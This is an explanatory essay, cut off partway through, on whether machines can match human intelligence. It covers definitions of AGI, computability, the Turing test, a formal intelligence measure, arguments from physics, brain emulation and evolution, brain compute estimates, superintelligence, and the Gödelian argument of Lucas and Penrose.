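# Can Machines Match Human Intelligence? The Arguments, and How to Judge Limits in Advance

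## What would it mean for a machine to match human intelligence?

Human-level artificial intelligence, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a machine that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do, including reasoning, learning, planning, remembering, holding a conversation and solving unfamiliar problems. Since the first electronic computers ran in the 1940s, people have argued about whether such a machine is possible. Sceptics deny or doubt that it is, for reasons that range from theorems of logic to the complexity of the brain. Much of today's argument concerns large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained first to predict text and then to carry out tasks.

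The term "AGI" is much newer than the argument over whether machines can match human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Its meaning has since drifted. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser quotes Google vice president Blaise Agüera y Arcas as saying that many people now use "AGI" to mean superhuman intelligence, or use it when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

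### Ability and mind

An older label, "strong AI", has a similar problem. In everyday use it means human-level AI, which is about what a machine can do. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used it for the thesis that a suitably programmed computer literally understands things and has a mind. He had no objection to what he called "weak AI", the view that computers are powerful tools for studying the mind.

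Searle's argument against strong AI uses a thought experiment about a room that answers questions in Chinese. He assumes that the answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, and the dispute is over whether anything in the room understands them. Someone could therefore accept all of Searle's paper and still expect machines to do all the mental work that people do. Someone could also believe that a machine with human abilities would have a mind, but that nobody will ever build one. Many bad arguments in this area confuse the question of whether machines can match human abilities with the question of whether they would have minds.

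### What a computer can compute

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device now called a Turing machine. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. For a given state of the machine and the symbol it reads, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to switch to. The tape is as long as the job requires. A problem is computable if some table of rules always reaches the right answer after a finite number of steps.

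Nobody has found a step-by-step method that the device cannot carry out, even though it looks feeble. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made this plausible by describing a human clerk who follows a book of rules exactly and has unlimited paper. A digital computer does the clerk's job, with a memory in place of the paper and the rulebook. Digital computers are also universal, meaning that any one of them can mimic any other, though not necessarily at the same speed, if it has enough storage and the right program. It doesn't matter what the parts are made of. Turing pointed out that Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine, a nineteenth-century design, would have worked with wheels and cards. So the claim that no computer could ever do something, leaving aside speed and memory, means that no program could do it.

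There are things that no program can do. The standard example is the halting problem: given any program and its input, work out whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Suppose somebody had a checker that always got this right. They could then write a contrary program that takes the text of any program, uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own text, and then does the opposite, looping for ever if the verdict is "stops" and stopping if the verdict is "runs for ever". Feed the contrary program its own text and the checker's verdict is wrong either way. So there is no such checker. (Whether people can escape limits of this kind is a separate matter, and it needs its own argument.)

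Some computable problems are still impractical to solve, because the time or memory they need grows too fast with the size of the problem for anyone to solve large cases. These problems are called intractable.

### Turing's test

Turing thought the question "Can machines think?" was too vague to be worth discussing, so he replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's part, and the question becomes whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. In the version that became famous as the Turing test, the judge has to tell a machine from a person. The standard in Turing's own forecast was that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of giving the right answer after five minutes.

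The conversation is typed so that only intellectual abilities count, and not looks, voice or strength. Turing admitted that a machine might fail because it thinks very differently from a person, so failing shows little, but he was content with a test in which success would be informative. How informative depends a lot on the judge and the length of the conversation, since five minutes of chat covers a small part of what people can do. Turing was asking whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well, regardless of what the machines of 1950 could do.

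### Which people?

"Almost all the cognitive tasks a person can do" doesn't specify which person. The online essay *If your AGI definition excludes most humans it sucks* argues for the average person, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and a definition that most of them fail is flawed. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar a little higher, at a well-educated adult, and explicitly excludes the combined skills of all such adults. It divides intelligence into ten abilities, taken from a leading theory of human mental testing, and gives each a tenth of the marks. GPT-5, a 2025 model long since overtaken by newer ones, got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, a gap that an average over tasks can hide.

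Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose giving people and machines the same unpublished tasks and comparing them on ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. The people would be a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system might beat the median person on all ten faculties, or reach the 99th percentile on all ten. Even reaching the 99th percentile would not show that it matched the best humans, because a practical sample is unlikely to include them. Requiring the system to match the top scorer in the sample would be somewhat stricter, but a maximum is hard to estimate reliably.

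The comparison group matters as much as the percentile. Morris and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, proposed a scale in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (2023). *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists its upper levels as the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of *skilled* adults, followed by performance beyond all humans. The median adult cannot translate Finnish at all, so a machine would need far more ability to match the median Finnish translator, who does it professionally.

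There are at least three standards for comparing a machine with humans. The lowest is matching an average person, which is closest to the working definition of human-level AI. Matching the best experts in every field is much harder, and no human has ever done it. Surpassing all humans is harder still, and could mean outperforming each person individually or outperforming people working together. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) uses the second meaning and describes superintelligence as more capable than large organisations of people. Legg's scale, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of minimal AGI*, runs from "minimal AGI", which can do what most people typically do, through "full AGI", which can also do things like develop new scientific theories, to superintelligence.

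All of these bars concern level of ability, which is separate from breadth. Musser notes that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. In September 2026, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced that AGI had arrived, but AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that he gave no definition. Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026) reports that Legg replied that this was premature, but Legg may have been using a different bar.

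### A formula for intelligence

All these definitions use people as the ruler. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a measure that would apply to any agent at all, and started from an informal idea: intelligence is a general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, task or world that sends the agent observations and rewards. In one of their examples the agent guesses how many heads two tossed coins will show, and earns a reward when it is right. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to guess one head every time. If they are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess. The formula adds up performance of this kind over every environment there is:

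$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the score, the "universal intelligence" of the agent $\pi$. The agent is any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all computable environments in which the total reward never exceeds 1.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
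- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A long random string has high complexity.
- $2^{-K(\mu)}$ is the weight on that environment, and it halves with every extra bit. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024; one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

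Infinitely many environments can't all count equally, so some weighting is unavoidable. Giving simpler ones more weight follows Occam's razor. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, people answer 10, although the polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, and agents that expect simple patterns likewise score higher under the formula. Agents that do well in many environments also score higher. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue does superbly in one fairly complex environment and badly nearly everywhere else, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked.

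Nobody can compute the score exactly, because it depends on $K$, which is uncomputable. To be certain that a program is the shortest description of something, one would have to know what every shorter program eventually produces. Some of those programs run for ever, and no procedure can always tell which ones do (the halting problem). A longer search may find a shorter description, but in general it cannot prove that none shorter exists. The sum also has infinitely many terms, so any real test must use a sample. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) attempts such a test, arguing that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. $K$ also depends somewhat on the choice of programming language, and a different choice can change which of two agents scores higher.

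A more basic problem for judging human-level AI is that the formula includes no human benchmark. Legg and Hutter did not know how a person would score, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might do comparatively well, since much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The formula does give a precise sense in which intelligence comes in degrees and depends only on performance, whatever goes on inside the system.

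The agent with the highest possible score, a theoretical construction by Hutter called AIXI, faces two obstacles that people tend to confuse, one of logic and one of resources. AIXI is not computable, because $K$ is not. Legg and Hutter add that even if $K$ were computable, working out AIXI's choices would take far too much computation.

### Five ways to mean "never"

Claims that machines cannot match people need the same sorting. For example, the sentence "Machines will never do original mathematics" can express at least five claims, which can be ordered from the boldest to the most modest.

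| Claim | What the sentence then means | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Logically impossible | No program could do it, even with unlimited time and memory | A proof from premises that both sides accept |
| Physically impossible | A program could do it in the abstract, but no device that obeys the laws of physics could run it | A named law, and a calculation of what the task requires |
| Impossible in practice | Physics allows it, but the cost is beyond anything people could pay | A lower bound on the cost by any route |
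| Impossible by a given method | Language models, say, cannot do it, though another kind of machine might | A serious attempt by that method |
| Not soon | A machine will do it, but only after some date | A date, a task and a judge, fixed in advance |

If it is logically impossible for a machine to match human intelligence, then it is also physically impossible, impossible in practice, beyond every method and not going to happen soon. None of these weaker claims implies that it is logically impossible. For example, ten years of failure by language models would be decent evidence that language models can't match human intelligence, but not that it is logically impossible for a machine to do so. Even if one method can't work, success could still come soon, because a different kind of machine might succeed next year.

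Turing's paper mentions computers with an unlimited store, which illustrate the difference between logic and physics. The idea contains no contradiction, but engineers can only ever have built a finite part of such a machine. A program that goes through every possible string of symbols and keeps the valid proofs illustrates the practical rung. Given enough time, it will find any proof there is. But with an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about $10^{34}$ strings of just 20 symbols, and checking them at a billion billion a second would take some 300 million years. This rules out listing strings as a practical method but doesn't rule out cleverer ways of finding proofs, which is why the test in the table requires a bound that covers every method.

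Method claims depend on what counts as part of the method. For example, a claim about language models must specify whether a model that can call on a proof-checking program still counts as a language model. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole system, including its built-in tools, and concede that the intelligence people attribute to a model then depends on the tools around it. A sceptic about language models needs to decide what counts before the test, because afterwards there will be a strong temptation to change the definition to fit the result.

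VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that in November 2026 AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. If original mathematics means proving what nobody had been able to prove, machines now take part in it, and the sentence is hard to defend on any rung. But the same article notes that human researchers still set the agenda and supply the initial strategies, and a sceptic may answer that this was the original part. That position is reasonable, but it is a new claim that needs its own rung on the ladder and its own test. One such test would be to give a system no problem and no strategy, and have mathematicians judge the results without knowing where they came from. A sceptic who replies that the proof does not count because the machine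 never understood it has moved to Searle's question, which no theorem proved by a machine could settle.

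## Why might a machine equal or exceed the human mind?

Human brains are physical objects that prove theorems, hold conversations and learn new trades, so some arrangement of matter can do these things. Nearly everyone who thinks human-level AI is possible starts from there. It takes further argument to show that a computer in particular could do what a brain does, more to show that people could find the right program, and still more to show that the resulting machine could outdo people.

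### The argument from physics

The claim that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step method is called the Church–Turing thesis, after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. The thesis implies nothing about brains, because a brain may not be following a step-by-step method. The physicist Deutsch (1985), in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer*, proposed that a single universal computer, operating by finite means, can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system". This stronger claim is called the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle.

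A computer simulates a system "perfectly" if, however someone sets up the system and whatever they measure after it runs, the computer produces each possible result with the same probability as the system itself. It operates by "finite means" if, at each step, only a finite part of it moves, the motion depends only on a finite part, and the rule for the motion has a finite description.

Besides the principle, the argument needs only the premise that a brain is a finite physical system. If both are true, there is a program that makes a universal computer respond to any input as the brain would, with the same probabilities. Everything a person achieves by thinking shows up in these responses, so the program would match the person's abilities.

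An ordinary digital computer does not satisfy the principle as Deutsch stated it, because in classical physics a system's state can vary continuously, and a digital machine has to round it off. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer, which he argued could perfectly simulate anything that obeys quantum theory and has a finite-dimensional state space (roughly, a limited number of distinguishable states). The rounding probably doesn't matter for matching intelligence. Brains keep working despite small changes in temperature and chemistry, so an approximation whose errors are smaller than those changes should be good enough.

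Time and memory are a bigger problem for ordinary computers. They can compute every function that Deutsch's machine can, but they may need far more of both. Describing the general quantum state of $n$ two-state particles takes $2^n$ numbers. For 300 particles that is about $2\times10^{90}$, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An ordinary computer could in principle simulate a brain particle by particle, but no computer with enough memory could ever exist. A practical simulation is possible only if a much coarser description of the brain is good enough.

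In 1985 Deutsch wrote that the question of whether the principle is true "must remain open" until physicists understood the universe better. He found some support in the physics of black holes, which suggests that a region with surface area $A$ has at most $\exp(Ac^3/4\hbar G)$ distinguishable states, where $c$ is the speed of light, $\hbar$ is the reduced Planck constant and $G$ is the gravitational constant. For a sphere with a radius of 10 centimetres, the limit is about $10^{68}$ bits of information, which is very large but finite. He also stressed that a physical theory could describe a device that solves the halting problem, which no algorithm can do, and still be logically consistent. He considered the principle empirical in the same way as conservation of energy, because a well-tested theory that contradicted it would refute it, although no single observation could.

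Deutsch later became much more confident. In an essay abridged by the Oxford Martin School (2012), he writes that AGI "must be possible" because computation is universal. In the longer version, as quoted in *David Deutsch on why we don't have AGI yet*, he adds that he proved this universality in the 1980s. But in 1985 he argued only that his computer can simulate a system if the system obeys quantum theory and has finitely many dimensions. That condition has good support, so the principle is probably true, but "must" is too strong.

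### Three objections to it

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reject the argument from physics on three grounds. They are strict materialists, so they do not appeal to a soul or anything else outside physics.

Landgrebe and Smith first object that the principle is a conjecture and that physics offers only incomplete models of nature. Both points are correct, and they are a good reply to anyone who says physics has settled the matter, but they give no reason to think the brain is an exception. A sceptic who thinks it is would need to identify a process in the brain that no computer could simulate. The physicist Roger Penrose has proposed such a process, but Landgrebe and Smith don't rely on one. They explicitly do not claim that a complex system's dynamics would be uncomputable once known.

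Landgrebe and Smith object that nobody can know what the simulation would require, which is the equations and starting state for roughly $10^{26}$ interacting particles, along with the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. This seems to rule out copying a particular person particle by particle. It doesn't refute the claim that such a program is possible in principle, because a program can exist even if nobody can find it, but it does make that claim of little use to an engineer. The practical question is then whether a coarser model would do, and Landgrebe and Smith argue separately, from the mathematics of complex systems, that no adequate model is available.

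Finally, they say that even an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one possible history of a system whose past is a poor guide to its future, and would not be able to predict an open environment. I find it hard to see why a proponent of machine intelligence would need a model that could.

A person also lives through only one course of events, and people are bad at predicting open environments too. Human-level AI has to cope with the world about as well as a person does, and a simulated brain connected to cameras and microphones would react to events as they happened. A weather model run a year ahead will put storms on the wrong days, but the storms will still be realistic. Similarly, a simulated person might not say what the original would have said, but could still make sense. The objection does rule out using a simulation to forecast what a particular person will do.

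### Copying the brain

The philosopher David Chalmers tries to get from physics to something people might actually build. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out what he calls the emulation argument:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

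"Before long" means within centuries. Defeaters, such as a nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest, are things that stop people from using an ability they have. A machine is any complex system of parts that interact according to laws. An emulation has to reproduce only approximate patterns of behaviour, a much lower standard than Deutsch's.

Someone who denies the first premise has to hold that something non-mechanical affects what the brain does. Chalmers takes this seriously, since he has some sympathy with the view that consciousness is not physical. But he sees little evidence that anything non-physical affects neurons in a way that no emulation could capture. Penrose suggests that the brain uses physics that can't be computed. Chalmers replies that an artificial system could use the same physics, since human-level AI doesn't have to be a conventional computer.

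Searle would object to the third premise because an emulation might have no understanding. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour, which is also the right measure for a question about abilities.

The second premise, that people will be able to make an emulation, is the weakest. Chalmers supports it partly by saying that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, but this shows only that an emulation is possible in principle. To argue that people will be able to make one, he relies on the steady progress of neuroscience and computing, with no limit in sight. Landgrebe and Smith's objection that the equations and starting states are unobtainable did little to weaken Deutsch's argument, but it directly challenges this one, because progress can stall where the missing measurements become too hard to make.

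### What evolution shows

Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution, which produced human intelligence mechanically and without foresight. Engineers have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence too, and much faster, without needing to copy anything.

*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) cautions that the mere fact that humans evolved may be no evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Suppose that intelligence is so hard to evolve that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life ever produces it. The people on that planet would still find that evolution had produced them, just as people would on a planet where intelligence evolves easily.

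Whether it is evidence of anything depends on an unresolved dispute about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the dispute with a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms, and if it lands tails, a thousand. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were picked at random from everyone who exists. You were certain to be in the first ten rooms on heads but had only a 1 per cent chance on tails, so heads is now 100 times as likely as tails. The self-indication assumption adds that your existence favours hypotheses with more observers. This favours tails by 100 to 1, which cancels the evidence from the room number and makes the odds even.

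The two rules lead to very different conclusions about how easily intelligence evolves. Under the first, the fact that it evolved here is no evidence that it was easy, because everyone who could ask the question comes from a planet where it evolved. The second favours an easy path to intelligence by a factor of around $10^{1000}$, because an easy path would mean vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom remark that someone who accepts the second rule should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence isn't that hard to evolve, even despite very strong contrary evidence. Many people will take this as a reason to distrust the second rule.

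Abilities that evolved more than once provide better evidence. An observer's own ancestors must have evolved every ability that intelligence requires, but no selection effect requires other lineages to have done so. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny worm-like creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, and octopuses evolved memory, visual communication and tool use independently. Crows are also distant relatives of humans, and one named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. So those abilities, at least, don't seem to need extraordinary luck to evolve.

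This evidence doesn't cover the earliest or latest steps toward human intelligence. The worm-like ancestor already had a nervous system, which evolved only once, and only humans have gone from crow-level to human-level intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, under the first rule, the record is still consistent with intelligence being extremely hard to evolve, although it rules out many particular ways this could have been so.

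Even if human intelligence evolved by a one-in-$10^{1000}$ fluke, the brain is still a working arrangement of matter, so the selection effect doesn't undermine the claim that human-level AI is possible. It does weaken the claim that intelligence is easy to find, and therefore Chalmers's claim that AI will arrive "before long". The effect matters less if engineers can learn enough from existing brains to avoid repeating evolution's search.

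### Who has to prove what?

In *Will AI Succeed?*, the computer scientist William Rapaport (2022) places the burden of proof on the sceptic. He treats AI as the study of how much of cognition is computable. Computability is a mathematical notion, so in his view only a mathematical or logical proof could show that cognition is not computable, as Turing proved of the halting problem. People have proposed such proofs, most famously from Gödel's theorem, but none has won general acceptance.

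He contrasts this with a common kind of bad argument. The sceptic lists what minds do, finds that no known mathematical method can do it, and concludes that it is impossible. That conclusion needs the further premise that there are no other methods to discover. Before Newton and Leibniz invented calculus, a physicist could have argued in the same way that nobody would ever understand the motion of the planets. Barry Smith told Rapaport that hoping for new methods was like defending perpetual motion machines. Rapaport answered that there are independent arguments against perpetual motion, and that whether there are any against AI is what they were debating.

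Rapaport concludes only that there is no currently known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed, and he explicitly leaves out physical limits. So even if he is right, a sceptic could win the practical argument without proving that anything is non-computable, for example by showing that every program for some essential task would take longer than the age of the universe to run.

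His standard is also odd, as he acknowledges. "Cognition" is an informal notion, and nobody can give a mathematical proof about something that has no mathematical definition. Taken literally, he is asking sceptics for a proof that he believes they can't give. But they could still try to pick one aspect of cognition, define it precisely and prove that no program has it. It is fair to ask for that, and decades of failure to do it are some evidence that no such proof exists, though not that anyone knows how to write the program.

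### How much computing does a brain do?

If a brain's work is computable, one can ask how fast a computer would have to be to do it. Speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), where each operation is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point. In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods of estimating the required speed. He concluded in his summary for Open Philanthropy, the foundation that published the work, that $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain.

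Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022, has a peak speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s at the low precision that neural networks typically use, and newer chips are faster. So on Carlsmith's estimate, one chip may be enough. The estimate is very uncertain, though, and a rough calculation shows why. Shulman and Bostrom give the cost of simulating a single neuron at several levels of detail, and put the number of neurons in a human brain at just under $10^{11}$. Multiplying the two gives the following:

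| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a brain | Chips at $10^{15}$ FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons treated as units | 1 to 10 | $10^{11}$ to $10^{12}$ | a thousandth of one, or less |
| Very simple neurons | 1,000 | $10^{14}$ | a tenth of one |
| Electrically realistic neurons | 1.2 million | about $10^{17}$ | about 120 |
| Neurons modelled in many compartments | about $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | about $10^{20}$ to $10^{21}$ | about 120,000 to 1.2 million |

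Estimates of the computing power needed to match the brain vary by a factor of about ten billion, depending on how much of a neuron's activity matters for thinking. Carlsmith's figure is towards the low end, which makes sense because he was estimating what it takes to do the brain's tasks, not to reproduce its biology. The chip's peak speed also overstates its performance in practice, because it spends part of its time waiting for data to arrive from memory.

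Even if Carlsmith's estimate of $10^{15}$ FLOP/s is right, a fast enough computer still needs the right program. Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when Shulman and Bostrom were writing, ran at $10^{16}$ FLOP/s, ten times that estimate, but nobody knew how to make it think like a person. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the main bottleneck was software. Deutsch thought the missing piece was a philosophical account of how people create new explanations, and that a single very good idea might supply it. He also wrote in 2012 that the field had made no progress in six decades, a claim that language models have since made outdated.

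Finding a program can take far more computation than running it. Shulman and Bostrom estimated the computing power needed to replay the evolution of nervous systems, assuming about $10^{25}$ neurons alive at any time and a billion years of evolution simulated in one year. They got between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ FLOP/s, so even the low figure is $10^{16}$ times Carlsmith's estimate for running one brain. A more efficient search would need far less, since most of evolution's selection acted on other traits, such as immune systems, but they could not say whether the saving would be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Training a neural network is a different kind of search, so the estimate can't tell us how much computation it will take to develop human-level AI. It does show why comparing a chip with a brain can't tell us when human-level AI will arrive.

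### Beyond the human level

Chalmers describes two steps beyond human intelligence. The first is AI+, a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human. The second is AI++, a system at least as far beyond that human as that human is beyond a mouse.

He argues for AI+ on the grounds that people will probably reach human-level AI by a method they can keep improving. Having babies reliably creates human intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce geniuses. Emulation has a similar limit, because copying a brain more faithfully doesn't make the copy more intelligent than the original. But if a learning algorithm produces a system as intelligent as a person, its designers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer, and it would be a strange coincidence if every improvement stopped working at exactly that point.

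Chalmers considers two reasons why machines might not exceed human intelligence and finds neither very plausible: humans may already be as intelligent as anything can be, or people may be unable to create anything cleverer than themselves. Shulman and Bostrom note that greater intelligence often requires more energy and a slower childhood, so evolution favours it only when the benefits outweigh these drawbacks. Such constraints limited human brains, but they don't apply to a building full of computers with its own power supply. In the debate *Is Superintelligence Impossible?* (Brockman, 2019), Chalmers pointed to the AlphaZero family of programs, which taught themselves Go from scratch and came to play it better than any human. There was no barrier at the level of the best human players, at least in this one game.

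A machine could also exceed people without being cleverer. An emulated brain running 1,000 times faster than a biological one would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Deutsch notes that people could easily copy an AGI program onto many computers, so the first artificial engineer could become ten thousand as soon as there were enough computers to run them. Chalmers doesn't count speed alone as intelligence, but speed and copying do count if the standard is how much a machine can get done compared with a person or a large organisation.

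Chalmers quotes a 1996 calculation by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, which assumes that computers double in speed for every two years of work by their designers. Once the designers are themselves computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and so on. The series $2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots$ adds up to four years, after which speed is infinite. Chalmers points out that physics forbids infinite speed. Manufacturing would limit the speedup long before that, because a chip designer who thinks twice as fast doesn't make a factory build chips twice as fast. Yudkowsky later marked the article as obsolete.

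The step to AI++ relies on an idea from the statistician I. J. Good. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that is better than people at all intellectual activities could design a better machine than people can, which could then design a better one still. Chalmers identifies the crucial assumption, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems, and calls it the proportionality thesis. If each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, 49 generations multiply intelligence by more than 100. But if the gains halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, even an infinite series of generations raises intelligence by only about 21 per cent. Both patterns are consistent with Good's reasoning, and only experience with real systems can show which is more accurate.

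Talk of intelligence being "10 per cent" greater also assumes a scale that nobody has. Chalmers avoids this problem by replacing intelligence with a specific ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming. If programs can write other programs that are better at programming than they are, programming ability will increase rapidly, and so will other abilities to the extent that they depend on it. He notes that the process wouldn't have to start from human-level intelligence overall. It would also raise some abilities much more than others, and is more likely to improve the ability to do science than the ability to be happy. There is therefore quite a strong case that machines could exceed people, but the claim that they could exceed people by as much as people exceed mice is much more speculative.

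### Possible, but not worth building?

Daniel Dennett, the other philosopher in the 2019 debate, accepted nearly all of this but expected very little of it to happen. He thought conscious AI was possible because people are conscious and consist only of tiny mechanisms, "robots made of robots made of robots". But he added, "we're not going to see it". He compared it to a bridge across the Atlantic, which is possible to build but which nobody will build in a thousand years, because it would cost too much and be foolish. He thought that the world already has plenty of conscious agents, that people need intelligent tools, and that artificial colleagues would create more problems than they solved.

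Dennett was predicting what Chalmers calls a defeater, that people won't want to let AI systems act for themselves. Chalmers replied that they would have strong incentives to do so. Tesla's cars once showed the driver a route, and the company later added a button that let the car follow it. In war and finance, people who wait for a human to approve each decision may lose to rivals who don't.

Chalmers has the stronger argument about autonomy. A bridge across the Atlantic is useless until it reaches the other side, whereas each small increase in a machine's independence can be worth making on its own. But Dennett's prediction was about conscious agents that can take responsibility for what they do. Armies and banks could get everything they want from machines that have all the abilities of a person but aren't conscious, so Dennett could still be right that nobody will ever build a conscious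 one.

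## Does Gödel's theorem set minds above machines?

The best-known attempt to prove that no machine can match a human mind relies on a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas made the argument famous in 1961, and Roger Penrose developed it in two books, *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). It is the kind of argument Rapaport asks sceptics for, because it starts from a mathematical proof, but nearly all logicians think it fails.

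### An unprovable sentence

The theorem is about formal systems, which consist of axioms (starting statements) and rules for deriving further statements from them. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, gives David Hilbert's definition of a proof: a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones. For example, if the list already contains $A$ and "if $A$ then $B$", the next line can be $B$. Checking such a list takes no insight, so a computer can do it. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent system proves every statement, true or false.

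Gödel's first incompleteness theorem applies to any consistent formal system that a computer could check and that includes basic arithmetic. For every such system, there is a true sentence about whole numbers that the system cannot prove.

To find one, Gödel needed a sentence about numbers that was also about proofs. He gave every formula and every proof a code number, much as a computer stores text as numbers. Whether one number is the code of a proof of another is then a question of arithmetic, which anyone can settle by calculation. The harder part is getting a sentence to refer to itself, and this takes a trick:

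1. Let $U(x)$ be the formula "Take formula number $x$ and put the number $x$ in its blank; the result has no proof."
2. $U(x)$ has a code number too. Call it $u$.
3. Put $u$ in the blank of $U(x)$. The result is $U(u)$: "Take formula number $u$ and put the number $u$ in its blank; the result has no proof."
4. But formula number $u$ is $U(x)$, and putting $u$ in its blank gives $U(u)$. So $U(u)$ is true exactly if $U(u)$ has no proof.

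This sentence is usually called $G$. Suppose the system had a proof of $G$. Checking that proof is a finite calculation, which the system can reproduce, so it could also prove that $G$ has a proof, which is the negation of $G$. The system would then be inconsistent. So if the system is consistent, $G$ has no proof, and $G$ is therefore true.

The "if" in that last sentence is central to the debate. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, explains that the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then $G$ is true". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove $G$, which is impossible if the system is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

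### Lucas's argument

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

1. A machine has a finite number of parts, so it works from a finite set of assumptions and rules.
2. The truths of arithmetic that it can produce therefore correspond to the theorems of some formal system $S$.
3. If $S$ is consistent, the machine cannot produce the Gödel sentence $G(S)$ as true.
4. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that $G(S)$ is true.
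5. So a mind can do something that this machine can't.
6. The same goes for any other machine that anyone proposes, so no machine is a complete model of the mind.

Adding $G(S)$ to the machine as a new axiom makes a different machine, with a different Gödel sentence. A programmer could instead add a routine that generates one Gödel sentence after another forever. Lucas replies that this routine also follows a finite rule, so the enlarged machine still has a Gödel sentence, and that a mind can always see the truth of a sentence the machine cannot prove.

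Turing had already considered this sort of contest in 1950 and thought it proved little, because a person who beat one machine would not have beaten all machines at once. Lucas answers that he isn't claiming minds are superior. He argues that the mechanist (someone who thinks the mind is a machine) has to name one machine that can do everything a mind can do, and that a single failure rules that machine out.

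This is a fair reply, but it makes the conclusion much weaker than it first appears. Lucas expected people to build machines that outdo human minds in nearly all respects, and admitted that the question they can't answer is "niggling". Human-level AI only has to do *almost* all human cognitive tasks, so a machine that failed only on its own Gödel sentence would qualify. Lucas even allowed that a sufficiently complicated system might get its Gödel question right, but he would then say that its builders had created a mind and that it was no longer a machine in his sense.

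### Who can see that the system is consistent?

Most critics think the argument fails at step 4. Gödel's reasoning shows that $G(S)$ is true if $S$ is consistent, and the machine can prove that as well. To do better than the machine, a person has to know that $S$ is consistent.

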